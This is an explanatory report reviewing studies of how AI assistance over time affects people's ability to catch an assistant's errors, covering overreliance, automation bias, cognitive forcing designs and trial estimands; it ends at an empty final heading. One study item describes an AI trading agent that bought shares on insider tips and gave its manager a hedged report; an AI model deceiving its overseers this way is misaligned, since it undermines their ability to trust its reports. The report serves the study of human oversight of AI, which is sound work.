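# Measuring How Months of AI Assistant Use Affect People's Ability to Catch Its Errors

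## What catching an assistant's errors means, and why accuracy scores hide it

AI assistants are programs, most of them now running on large language models, that answer questions, draft text, write code and recommend decisions in response to requests in ordinary language. They make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is the person using them, such as a lawyer who reads a brief before filing it, a programmer who reviews a patch, or a rater who grades a model's answers so that its developer can train it further. Months of use could make that safeguard stronger or weaker, because users may learn where an assistant tends to go wrong but may also stop looking for its errors.

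Accuracy scores, which track how often the person and the assistant together reach the right answer, can hold steady or even rise while the person catches fewer of the assistant's errors. This is because following an assistant that is usually right gives the right answer on most tasks and a wrong one on only a few.

### The same score with fewer corrections

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions. The questions resemble the work of overseeing AI systems, such as judging whether an AI agent's message is deceptive or whether a household robot should carry out an instruction. Some raters worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in random order, each with a short rationale but without the model's confidence. Three raters answered each question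 in each condition, and their most common answer became the "committee" verdict.

Committees were right on 62.5% of questions when working alone and 61.7% when given the candidate answers, so the assistance made almost no difference to overall accuracy. The researchers also split the questions by whether Sonnet, answering by itself, got them right. With the candidate answers, committee accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on those it got right.

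These changes nearly cancel because Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions. The gain is worth 0.653 × 7.3, or about 4.8 points of overall accuracy, and the loss 0.347 × 16.1, or about 5.6. The difference is the 0.8 points by which the overall score fell. In whole questions, worked back from the percentages, it looks like this:

| | Questions | Committees right, alone | Committees right, with candidate answers | Change |
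|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 2,584 | 1,969 | 2,158 | +189 |
| Sonnet wrong | 1,373 | 504 | 283 | −221 |
| All | 3,957 | 2,473 | 2,441 | −32 |

The general rule is that, if an assistant is right on a share *p* of tasks,

change in overall accuracy = *p* × (change where it is right) + (1 − *p*) × (change where it is wrong).

The last term shrinks as assistants improve. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, the same 16-point drop would lower overall accuracy by 0.8 points, and a gain of less than one point on the assistant's correct answers would offset it. Accuracy therefore becomes a poorer guide to error-catching as errors become rarer, which is also when people have more reason to stop looking for them.

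Overall accuracy can also rise while accuracy on the questions the assistant gets wrong falls. In another condition, Google's Gemini 3 Flash broke each question into smaller ones and answered those it was confident about, leaving the rest to the rater. Committee accuracy rose to 64.5%, but on the questions that Gemini alone got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

Raters often missed errors even when they could see the right answer. On the deception questions, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another on the list was correct, only 11% of the raters who picked from the list picked the correct one. In one case, a trading agent had bought shares after insider tips and disclosed this to its manager in a hedged way. The three raters working alone all gave the reference answer, that the report was not deceptive, while the three who saw the candidate list all said it was deceptive, but with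 less confidence. The raters with the list seem to have accepted an answer they doubted.

Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and cannot show that they assigned raters at random, so they present the differences as observational, not as effects of the assistance. Some of the gap may come from differences in who took part in each study. Committee voting is a smaller concern, because individual raters using the candidate list also did worse on the questions Sonnet got wrong, by 12.6 points (95% interval 9.3 to 15.8, weighting the eight datasets equally).

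The way the study defines an error is a bigger problem. "Sonnet was wrong" refers to the answer Sonnet gave on its own, not to the advice a particular rater saw. On two datasets, Sonnet could search the web when answering alone but not when assisting, so raters probably received bad advice on some questions that count as "Sonnet right". Raters working alone also saw no output in which to catch errors, so the 36.7% is the share of questions Sonnet got wrong that people answered correctly. The researchers had also screened out datasets on which a test model did well, so errors were far more common than most users would encounter.

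An earlier study by several of the same researchers, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found a milder effect. It used 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second increase was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The safest reading of the two studies is that this kind of help improves accuracy where the assistant is right, but does little, and may do harm, where it is wrong.

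### Catches, misses and false alarms

A measure of error-catching has to separate four cases that the overall accuracy score combines. The assistant's output can be right or wrong, and in either case the person can accept it or object.

| | Output is wrong | Output is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Person objects | Catch | False alarm (underreliance) |
| Person accepts | Miss (overreliance) | Correct acceptance |

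The *catch rate* is the share of an assistant's wrong outputs that a person flags as wrong. The *false alarm rate* is the share of its correct outputs that the person flags as wrong. *Overreliance* means accepting a wrong output, and *underreliance* means rejecting a correct one. Suppose someone reviews 200 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and flags 12 of the wrong ones and 9 of the 180 correct ones. Their catch rate is 60% and their false alarm rate is 5%.

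Neither rate means much without the other, because a person who objects to everything catches every error but also rejects every correct output. With both rates, researchers can also separate a person's sensitivity (how well they tell wrong outputs from correct ones) from their criterion (how much evidence of error they need before objecting).

All of these terms describe what people do. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish overreliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is a state of mind. The raters in the insider-trading case gave the assistant's answer despite reporting low confidence, so they still count as overreliant. Ibrahim and colleagues also point out that some studies don't measure over- or underreliance, only whether the person and the AI together do better than the person alone, a comparison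 that would not have shown the 221 lost corrections.

Researchers define overreliance differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines it as accepting incorrect advice, as this report does. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a narrower definition, counting only cases where a person first had the right answer and then switched to the assistant's wrong one. The narrower definition has the advantage of excluding people who would have made the same mistake unaided. But it requires people to commit to an answer before seeing the assistant's, and few do that when they ask an assistant to draft a contract.

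Long outputs can be partly right, so an objection to one counts as a catch only if it is about the part that is wrong. If a two-page memo contains one false figure, a reader who complains about its tone has objected to a wrong output without catching the error.

### Automation bias and complacency

Psychologists studying pilots and other operators of automated systems encountered this problem long before chatbots existed. One of their terms, *automation bias*, recurs in the AI literature and means habitually relying on a machine's output instead of looking into the matter oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the standard definition from Mosier and colleagues in full. That definition covers both commission errors, in which a person follows bad advice, and omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine failed to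 flag it. An assistant that reviews a lease without flagging a ruinous clause can lead the reader into an omission error, and there is no false sentence on the screen for the reader to spot.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire for measuring *complacency*, describes it as an operator checking an automated system less often than they should and performing worse as a result. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) produced the first experimental evidence of this effect on performance in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the people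 with constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at noticing malfunctions the routine had missed. However, when watching for malfunctions was their only task, people did it very well regardless of the routine's reliability.

That last result matters for test design, because a volunteer whose only task is to check an assistant's answers may look far more vigilant than the same person would when busy at work.

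### Three things that can change over months

A person's catch rate may change with their knowledge of the subject, their knowledge of how this particular assistant fails, or the effort they put into checking. Researchers can't distinguish these causes from the catch rate alone, and each needs a different remedy.

Knowledge of the subject lets a tax accountant see that a deduction is not allowed, whoever proposed it. That knowledge is the accountant's own, so it should still be there when the assistant is switched off.

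A person can know how an assistant fails without being an expert in the subject. In one of Shi and colleagues' datasets, each question about a culture comes with several proposed answers to mark as true or false, and nearly always exactly one is true. Consider the questions that either Sonnet or the unassisted committee got right, but not both. When Sonnet marked several answers as true, the committee was right 96 times and Sonnet 23 times. When Sonnet marked exactly one, Sonnet was right 133 times and the committee 20 times. A regular user who noticed this pattern would know when to double-check Sonnet without having learned anything about the cultures. This knowledge may not carry over to other subjects, though. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which people struggled to generalise a language model's successes and failures from one domain to another. A developer can also make the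 knowledge obsolete overnight by replacing the model.

Checking effort is harder to measure, because time spent is a poor proxy for it. In one worked example from Shi and colleagues, three raters spent between 57 and 347 seconds on a question that Gemini had split into parts, compared with 27 to 80 seconds for raters working alone, yet all three arrived at the model's wrong answer. They presumably spent most of that time reading the model's reasoning.

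*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) offers a better definition, in which a check is an attempt to apply the rule that decides the matter, such as asking whether the people in a medical trial resemble the people a claim is about. This definition includes honest attempts that reach the wrong answer but excludes right answers copied from the assistant. Telling people to look for errors should restore at least some of their effort to check, but it would not restore lost knowledge.

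### Why people might improve, and why they might get worse

Months of use could make people better at catching an assistant's errors, partly through feedback. When code crashes or figures don't add up, users can see that the assistant was wrong, and often how. Trattner cites an experiment in which people who had experienced an aid's failures checked its advice more than people who had only heard about them. Over months, users could learn from such failures what mistakes the assistant typically makes. They may also learn from its good answers, since novices learn a lot from worked examples, especially if they explain the steps to themselves.

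People who let an assistant do the work may get worse at catching its errors because they get less practice at the work and come to trust the assistant. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, drawing on research into older forms of automation, adds that information from an automated system can reduce how often people cross-check.

Trattner has put the growth of trust into a formula. In his model, a person starts with a stated reliability and revises it with every verdict they see proved right or wrong:

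perceived reliability = (κ × stated reliability + verdicts proved right) / (κ + verdicts seen)

Here κ is the number of observed verdicts that the original statement is worth to that person. If someone hears that an assistant is 90% reliable and gives that statement the weight of ten verdicts, then after 40 correct verdicts in a row, the assistant's perceived reliability is (9 + 40) / 50, or 98%. The higher the perceived reliability, the less likely the person is to check, and in the model people learn mainly from the checks they make. Trattner has tested the theory only in simulations, which show how erosion could happen but are not evidence that it does.

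The model also gives its learners better feedback than ordinary users get. Its learners receive a correct explanation after every claim, so they always discover the assistant's errors, whereas ordinary users mainly discover the ones they catch. Suppose an assistant is wrong 10% of the time and its user catches one error in five. If the other errors never come to light, the assistant will seem to the user to be wrong only 2% of the time. That gives the user a reason to check less, and a user who checks less catches fewer errors, so the assistant seems even more accurate.

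Practice may not break this loop. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed human-factors experiments and found complacency and automation bias in both novices and experts. They concluded that simple practice did not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. It is unclear how far this applies to language models, which, unlike cockpit monitors, can explain their output and answer follow-up questions.

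Checking less can be reasonable when the assistant improves. If an assistant is wrong 10% of the time and its user catches half the errors, five in every hundred outputs slip through. If a better version is wrong 4% of the time and the user catches only a fifth of the errors, about three slip through. The user is better off, provided the remaining errors are no more serious than the old ones. They may be more serious. On detailed plans for a household robot that were unsafe, Shi and colleagues found that committee accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the candidate list. Ibrahim and colleagues expect more capable systems' errors to be harder to spot because the surrounding output is more convincing.

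A person can also improve in one way while getting worse in another. An analyst who has learned an assistant's weak points but now opens half as many of its sources could end the year with the same catch rate they started with.

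## What single-session studies of reliance and cognitive forcing show

Most experiments on reliance last a single session, so they can't show how an analyst's habits change over a year. They do show how much the catch rate depends on the way an interface presents answers, and a few also tested whether people learned anything they could use without the assistant.

### Making people think before they accept

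A *cognitive forcing function* is an interface feature that makes people think before they can accept an assistant's answer. The idea comes from medicine, where examples include checklists, time-outs before a diagnosis and a requirement to rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI assistance because explanations were not stopping people from following wrong advice. They suspected that people rarely make the effort to work through each explanation and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence. The mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression.

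In their experiment, people looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. They chose both ingredients from lists of about ten, so a random guess would get both right about 1% of the time. A simulated AI listed the ingredients on the plate and suggested four swaps, with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each. On a quarter of the questions, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing an ingredient that contained few.

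The researchers compared six designs. One had no AI. Two showed the suggestion and explanation straight away, and one of those added a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The other three were forcing designs:

- *On demand*: people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- *Update*: people decided first, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds.
- *Wait*: people saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

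Buçinca and her co-authors recruited 260 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed 199, having dropped 49 who kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate and 12 who saw only designs outside the main comparison. Each person tried two designs and answered 12 scored questions with each, three of them with a wrong suggestion. The results for the first step, finding the main source of carbohydrates, were:

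| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made a different mistake, AI wrong | – | 27% | 26% |

Forcing cut overreliance from 64% to 48%. It also more than tripled the share of right answers on the questions the AI got wrong. That recovered 19 of the 41 points lost with the ordinary designs, but people with no AI still did far better. For the complete swap, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance, although the share of right answers rose from 3% to 9%.

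Overall accuracy barely changed, so forcing must have lowered accuracy on the questions the AI got right. With ordinary designs, 0.56 = 0.25 × 0.08 + 0.75 × *x*, which puts accuracy on those questions (*x*) at about 72%. The same calculation gives about 67% for the forcing designs. These figures are rough because they are worked back from rounded averages, but they suggest that forcing partly made people readier to reject any suggestion (a lower criterion), not only better at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

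The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't say which is best.

### What forcing costs, and who benefits

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The average ratings support this only weakly. On five-point scales, people found the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64), but not more difficult. They trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use the system frequently (3.62 against 3.78), but both differences could be due to chance.

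The case for a trade-off rests mostly on correlations. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and liked least. Effortful designs may well annoy people, but the same correlation would appear if people who caught the AI's mistakes rated it lower because of them. In that case, a low rating would be a sign that the person was paying attention.

The researchers also measured participants' *need for cognition*, or how much they enjoy effortful thinking, and split them at the median. With forcing, overreliance fell from 77% to 57% in the high half and from 50% to 37% in the low half, though the low half's drop could be due to chance. The low half started lower only because they made more mistakes of their own. Forcing also lowered trust in the high half, from 3.89 to 3.56, while the low half's trust stayed at 3.93.

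The researchers conclude that cognitive forcing mainly helps people who already like thinking hard. That is plausible, but they tested the drop in each half of the participants separately. Testing whether the two drops differ would have given stronger evidence. Both halves became significantly better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong.

### Later tests of forcing

Cognitive forcing has not worked in every study. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study (n = 373) in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced when people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people with a low need for cognition. *AI Watchdog* also reports no known test of forcing as a defence against manipulation over a multi-turn conversation, which is how most people now use assistants.

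*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), by Sander de Jong and colleagues, tested a gentler design, in which people get part of an explanation and must work out the rest. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution, with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. That fits poorly with the theory behind forcing, which implies that people think harder when the interface withholds information.

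*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) offers a different theory that fits these results better. In this theory, people check an AI's answer when the effort is small compared with what they stand to gain, and forcing functions are one way to change that effort. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. With a full explanation of a route, a person can presumably add up the lengths and see whether the total is right. In the meal task, the main clue to the AI's mistake was an ingredient missing from its list, which is much harder to notice.

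### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied which parts of an AI's explanation help people check it. In their experiments at Google DeepMind, online raters judged whether sentences written by Gemini were factually accurate. An AI fact-checking assistant searched the web for each sentence, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence score.

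The researchers ran ten versions of the task with separate groups of raters, averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided, eight saw different parts of the assistant's output, and one saw a "debate" between two outputs supporting opposite verdicts. The main analysis covers the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. Its verdicts on these were right 60.5% of the time.

Only the version that showed just the search results and quotations clearly improved overall accuracy on these sentences. Raters who saw it were right 73.3% of the time, against 67.3% for unaided raters. They scored 79.3% against 71.3% where the assistant's hidden verdict was right. Where it was wrong, they scored 64.0% against 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdicts reached 86% where the assistant was right, but where it was wrong, their odds of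 a correct rating were about half those of unaided raters. The debate did not raise or lower accuracy.

Jain and colleagues acknowledge a limitation in how they count errors. They sort sentences by whether the assistant's final verdict was wrong, but a wrong verdict can follow from good quotations. Raters who saw only the evidence may therefore have received good information on many of the sentences that count as "AI wrong". This is a practical argument for showing raters only the evidence, since they get what the assistant found without its faulty conclusion. But the 64.0% is not a catch rate, because those raters had no verdict to reject.

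Warnings and money did not solve the problem. Raters saw warnings in several places in the interface that the assistant could mislead them. In a further experiment, the researchers offered a bonus equal to the hourly rate to anyone who got at least 80% right. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unaided raters on the sentences the assistant got wrong. Identifying an assistant's mistakes is much harder than knowing that it makes them, but warnings may make people more aware that errors exist. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had received a warning said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the AI's results, compared with 81.6% of those who had not received one.

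### When research confirms the wrong answer

Evidence seems to help people less once they have seen the assistant's answer. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each option was to be correct. They then read GPT-4's answer, revised their estimate, researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions on what to look up. The work took several weeks, but the researchers did not study change over that time, so the study belongs with the single-session evidence.

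GPT-4's suggested answers were right on 75% of the questions, and the participants knew that the suggestions were usually but not always right. After about 16 hours of research each, they scored 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them, so they would have done as well by accepting every suggestion.

The participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their research, even when those answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, but their notes show how the research misled them. Several took the absence of a clear contradiction as support, on subjects where they might not have recognised a contradiction. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions would lead a layperson towards the right answer.

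Showing people the case for the other side may work better. In an earlier experiment with 192 people, described more fully in the paper's 2025 extended version, half the participants read the model's arguments for both options before talking to it. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but had no clear advantage overall. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) gives a reason to expect this, arguing that most forcing designs explain only the option the machine prefers, even when they withhold the recommendation, so people get little help weighing the alternatives. However, the debate version in Jain and colleagues' experiments also presented both sides and made no difference.

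Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 study in which people who chatted with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 on average against 5.6). The researchers suspect that people simply gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy doesn't involve catching the model's errors, and it works only as long as people know things the model doesn't, so its advantage disappears as models improve.

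### Labels and track records

Lack of expertise can't explain the results of *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), a study of 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. A list marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect, so the fair grade was easy to work out. It was 8 for half the teachers, making the proposed grade too harsh, and 2 for the other half, making it too generous. The researchers also randomly varied whether they told teachers the proposed grade came from a colleague or an AI.

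The study measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the fair one. When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers were off by an average of 1.38 points if they thought a colleague had given it and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the error by an estimated 0.30 points, or 22% of the 1.38-point average. When the proposed grade was too generous, the label made no detectable difference.

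The 22% is less dramatic than it sounds. A teacher who left the grade at 5 would have been 3 points off, and teachers on average corrected only about half of that error under either label. That may be the larger finding, since the mistake was obvious. Every proposed grade was wrong, so the study could not measure false alarms.

The effect of the AI label was larger among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. These differences don't show that experience with technology makes people more deferential, because the study compared different people at one moment. Goulas and colleagues also urge caution about the differences between groups.

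Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, come closer to testing whether people learn from experience. In four experiments, people answered 30 reasoning questions, discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each, and could then change their answers. The adviser was a language model in most of the experiments. During the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers used the fifth to measure how far people still followed it.

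People learned to tell helpful models from unhelpful ones only when they saw the right answer after each conversation. With that feedback, they followed helpful models 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. Without it, they followed helpful models 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48%, and the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive. Trust tended to start high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes, rather than building gradually as the model proved helpful.

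The questions were deliberately hard. In a trial run, people got 47% of them right, slightly worse than a coin toss, so they had little chance of spotting bad advice from their own knowledge. People who know their subject would probably do better. Still, the result supports the worry that undiscovered errors don't damage an assistant's reputation. It also suggests that five or even five hundred conversations may teach people little about an assistant's reliability if they never find out which answers were right.

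### Whether an interface can teach

A forcing function may help people catch more errors while it is switched on without teaching them anything that lasts. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested directly for lasting learning. Participants compared pairs of meals and said which contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on a single fact, such as avocados being a significant source of fat. Each fact came up in three different questions, which participants answered first without help, then with some form of help, then without help again.

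The researchers scored improvement as a share of the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (later score − first score) / (1 − first score)

Someone who goes from 50% to 67% has a gain of 0.34, because the 17-point increase is divided by the 50 points they could have gained. If the score falls, the difference is divided by the first score instead. Gajos and Mamykina ran three experiments, each with one AI design and two comparison conditions without AI. In both comparison conditions, people learned whether their answer was right, and in one they also got an explanation afterwards.

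| AI design | Gain with the AI's help | Gain afterwards, without it | Gain afterwards: told right or wrong only | Gain afterwards: also given an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation (251 people) | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Decide first, then see both (268 people) | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only (221 people) | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

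All three designs improved people's choices while the AI was available. Only the third, which gave an explanation without a recommendation, taught people more than they learned from being told whether they were right, and a replication found the same. People remembered the fact in the explanation when they had to work out for themselves which meal it favoured, but mostly forgot it when they were also given a recommendation.

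The second row matters most for cognitive forcing. Deciding first is the *update* design from 2021, one of three that together reduced overreliance, but here it taught people nothing extra. Gajos and Mamykina suggest it may work by making people reflect on what they already know and stick to it, without getting them to take in what the AI tells them. The two studies used different tasks, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but they show that a design can improve decisions in the moment without any extra learning a few minutes later.

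The simulated AI in these experiments was always right, so they could not test whether people catch errors. Nobody knows how much people would learn from an explanation-only assistant that was sometimes wrong, and they might learn its mistakes. The typical session lasted about six minutes. People with a high need for cognition learned more from the explanation-only design than others did (0.388 against 0.255), similar to the pattern from 2021.

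Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, found a way to teach people while still giving them a recommendation. Their assistant recommended exercises. Ordinary explanations list everything in favour of the recommended option. A *contrastive* explanation gives only the reasons that option is better than the one the person would probably have chosen, based on the points where the two differ. To write one, the system needs a second model that predicts the typical human choice.

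In an experiment with 628 people, contrastive explanations, which compare the AI's choice with the one a person was predicted to make, improved participants' own decision-making more than ordinary explanations did. Participants' decisions with the AI were just as accurate. Comparing the AI's choice with a random alternative seemed to work less well, but that difference was only marginally significant.

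Another group in the same experiment chose first, then saw an explanation comparing the AI's choice with theirs. They learned about as much and decided about as well as the group whose choices the system predicted, but felt less competent, less autonomous and less connected to the AI. This is clearer evidence than the 2021 correlations that having to choose first worsens users' experience, because the two groups performed about equally well and differed mainly in that requirement.

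### From today's catches to next year's

None of these experiments shows that a design that raises the catch rate today will still raise it in a year. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, points out that researchers have tested cognitive forcing mainly in single sessions, and gives reasons why its effects might not last. People may learn to respond to a repeated prompt without thinking, just as they dismiss familiar security warnings. Workplaces that reward speed may drop features that slow people down, particularly if a rival product offers the same help without them.

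A simple calculation shows how much could be lost this way. Suppose that people catch 60% of errors when they engage with the forced step and 30% when they click through it. If *e* is the share of tasks on which they engage, then

catch rate = *e* × 60% + (1 − *e*) × 30%.

In a first session, when people engage on 80% of tasks, the catch rate is 54%. If engagement falls to 10% after some months, the catch rate drops to 33%, barely better than with no forcing. A single-session study measures only the first rate, and probably at its highest, while the feature is new and participants know researchers are watching.

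Forcing could also build a habit, so that people who have repeatedly had to commit to an answer keep doing so unprompted. De Jong raises the opposite possibility, that people come to depend on the prompt and stop monitoring themselves without it. A long study could distinguish these possibilities by turning the prompt off. If people have formed a habit, the catch rate should stay up. If they have been clicking through, the rate will already have fallen while the prompt was on. If they depend on the prompt, the rate will hold up until the prompt is turned off and then drop, perhaps below that of people who never had it.

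The effect of assistance can also change as raters become more skilled. Jain and colleagues later repeated several of their main experiments with raters from the same pool, who by then had more practice at fact-checking. Unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing evidence alone had been the best design in the first round, but it no longer helped on the sentences where the assistant was least confident. On those sentences, showing the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made raters significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

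That result is the closest this literature comes to a warning about long-term use, but it does not isolate the effect of practice with the assistant. The researchers did not assign people to practise, so some of the improvement may have come from weaker raters dropping out. The raters had also practised fact-checking in general, including on other teams' tasks, and not necessarily with this assistant. The result does show that an interface's effect depends on its users' skill, which is likely to change over months.

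### Which designs deserve a long trial

The best candidate is an assistant that shows evidence or explanations without a verdict. In one task, this helped raters where the assistant was right without measurably hurting them where it was wrong. In another, it taught people facts they could use on their own. No other approach here has support on both counts. The benefit disappeared among practised raters, which is a reason to run the trial. The main limitation is that many people use an assistant to get an answer or a finished draft. A developer could still withhold the verdict in tasks where the person's job is to judge, such as fact-checking, code review or grading.

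Having people decide before they see the AI's answer is also worth testing, even though it did poorly as a teaching method. Gajos and Mamykina tested whether novices learned new facts, not whether experts keep skills they already have. Doing the task themselves every time might protect experts' skills even if it doesn't improve them, and no single-session study could detect that. Each initial answer also shows what the person would have done unaided, and a run of hasty or careless answers would reveal that people were clicking through. Users seem to dislike the extra work, so the design may be realistic only on a sample of tasks. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos propose saving the most effective forcing functions for the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve the decision.

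Contrastive explanations, which explain why the AI's choice is better than the user's, are worth including because they add no extra step and so should be easier to tolerate over months of use. It is still unclear whether they help people catch errors. A fluent explanation could be just as persuasive when the AI is wrong, so a trial would need to include wrong recommendations and measure how often people catch them.

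The case for the other two designs from 2021 is weaker. A 30-second wait gives people time to think but no reason to, and after a few weeks most would probably spend it on something else. A button that reveals the answer takes one click, which could easily become automatic.

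## Choosing the effect to measure

Whether people get worse at catching an assistant's errors depends on the comparison. After six months with a coding assistant, a programmer might catch fewer of its mistakes than she did in her first week, fewer than a colleague who started using it today, or fewer than she would have if she had never used it. She might do worse only while the assistant is on, or continue to do worse after she turns it off. A study therefore needs to define its *estimand*, the exact comparison it sets out to estimate, by specifying the people studied, their exposure to the assistant, what they are compared with, and the outcome measured.

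### Four effects of assistance over time

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects for people who repeatedly make the same kind of decision with an algorithm's help, such as doctors making diagnoses. Each effect compares average results at a single moment between groups that differ only in when they had help. *Y*(past, now) is a group's average result, where 1 means assisted and 0 means unassisted. For example, *Y*(1, 0) is the average result of people who had help until today and have just lost it.

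Suppose an AI assistant writes patches and programmers review them. Their employer is testing a feature that adds the assistant's own comments to each patch, and decides at random who gets it and when. At month six, the programmers catch these shares of the faulty patches:

| | No comments today | Comments today |
|---|---|---|
| No comments until now | 50% | 40% |
| Comments until now | 44% | 30% |

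The four effects follow by subtraction:

| Effect | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 0) | 30 − 50 = −20 points |
| Immediate | *Y*(0, 1) − *Y*(0, 0) | 40 − 50 = −10 points |
| Habituation | *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 1) | 30 − 40 = −10 points |
| Skilling | *Y*(1, 0) − *Y*(0, 0) | 44 − 50 = −6 points |

The global effect always equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect, because *Y*(0, 1) cancels out. Here the comments do harm on the first day and six months of use doubles that harm, so a one-day pilot would have shown only half of it. A pilot could also make a helpful feature look harmful. If the long-term users had caught 55%, the habituation effect would be +15 points and the global effect +5, and the pilot would have led the employer to drop a feature that helps people once they are used to it.

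Comparing the same people before and after doesn't isolate habituation either. Suppose programmers with the comments catch 45% of faulty patches in month one and 30% in month six, but people seeing the comments for the first time in month six catch only 40%. Then ten points of the 15-point drop come from habituation, and the other five have some other cause, such as harder patches. Separating all these effects requires staggered start and stop dates, as in Wang and Baiocchi's "stepped double wedge" design.

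Few trials have examined whether an algorithm's effect on decisions changes with repeated use or lingers after its removal. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithm-assisted decisions, from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. Some people in every trial used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 trials (18.6%) examined either question. An AI tool did the search and the first round of coding, and one of the researchers corrected its answer on this point for 36 trials, so the exact count is less certain than the conclusion that few trials did so. In the median trial, each person made only 28 decisions, far fewer than they would make in months of use.

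Accuracy scores can hide a habituation effect, as they hid the lost corrections in Shi and colleagues' study. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's stylised models, people agree with the algorithm more often the longer they use it, whether or not it is right. If the algorithm is right on 90% of yes-or-no decisions and agreement rises by ten points, habituation raises accuracy by 8 points (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10) but lowers the catch rate by 10 points.

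In another model, people grow tired of the algorithm's mistakes and increasingly ignore it. Accuracy then falls while the catch rate rises, because people reject more of its advice, both good and bad. Wang and Baiocchi note that a declining benefit could come from either growing overreliance or growing disregard, and suggest interviews to find out which. Catch rates and false alarm rates would largely distinguish the two without interviews, since both rates fall in the overreliance model and rise in the disregard model.

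### What the comparison group did instead

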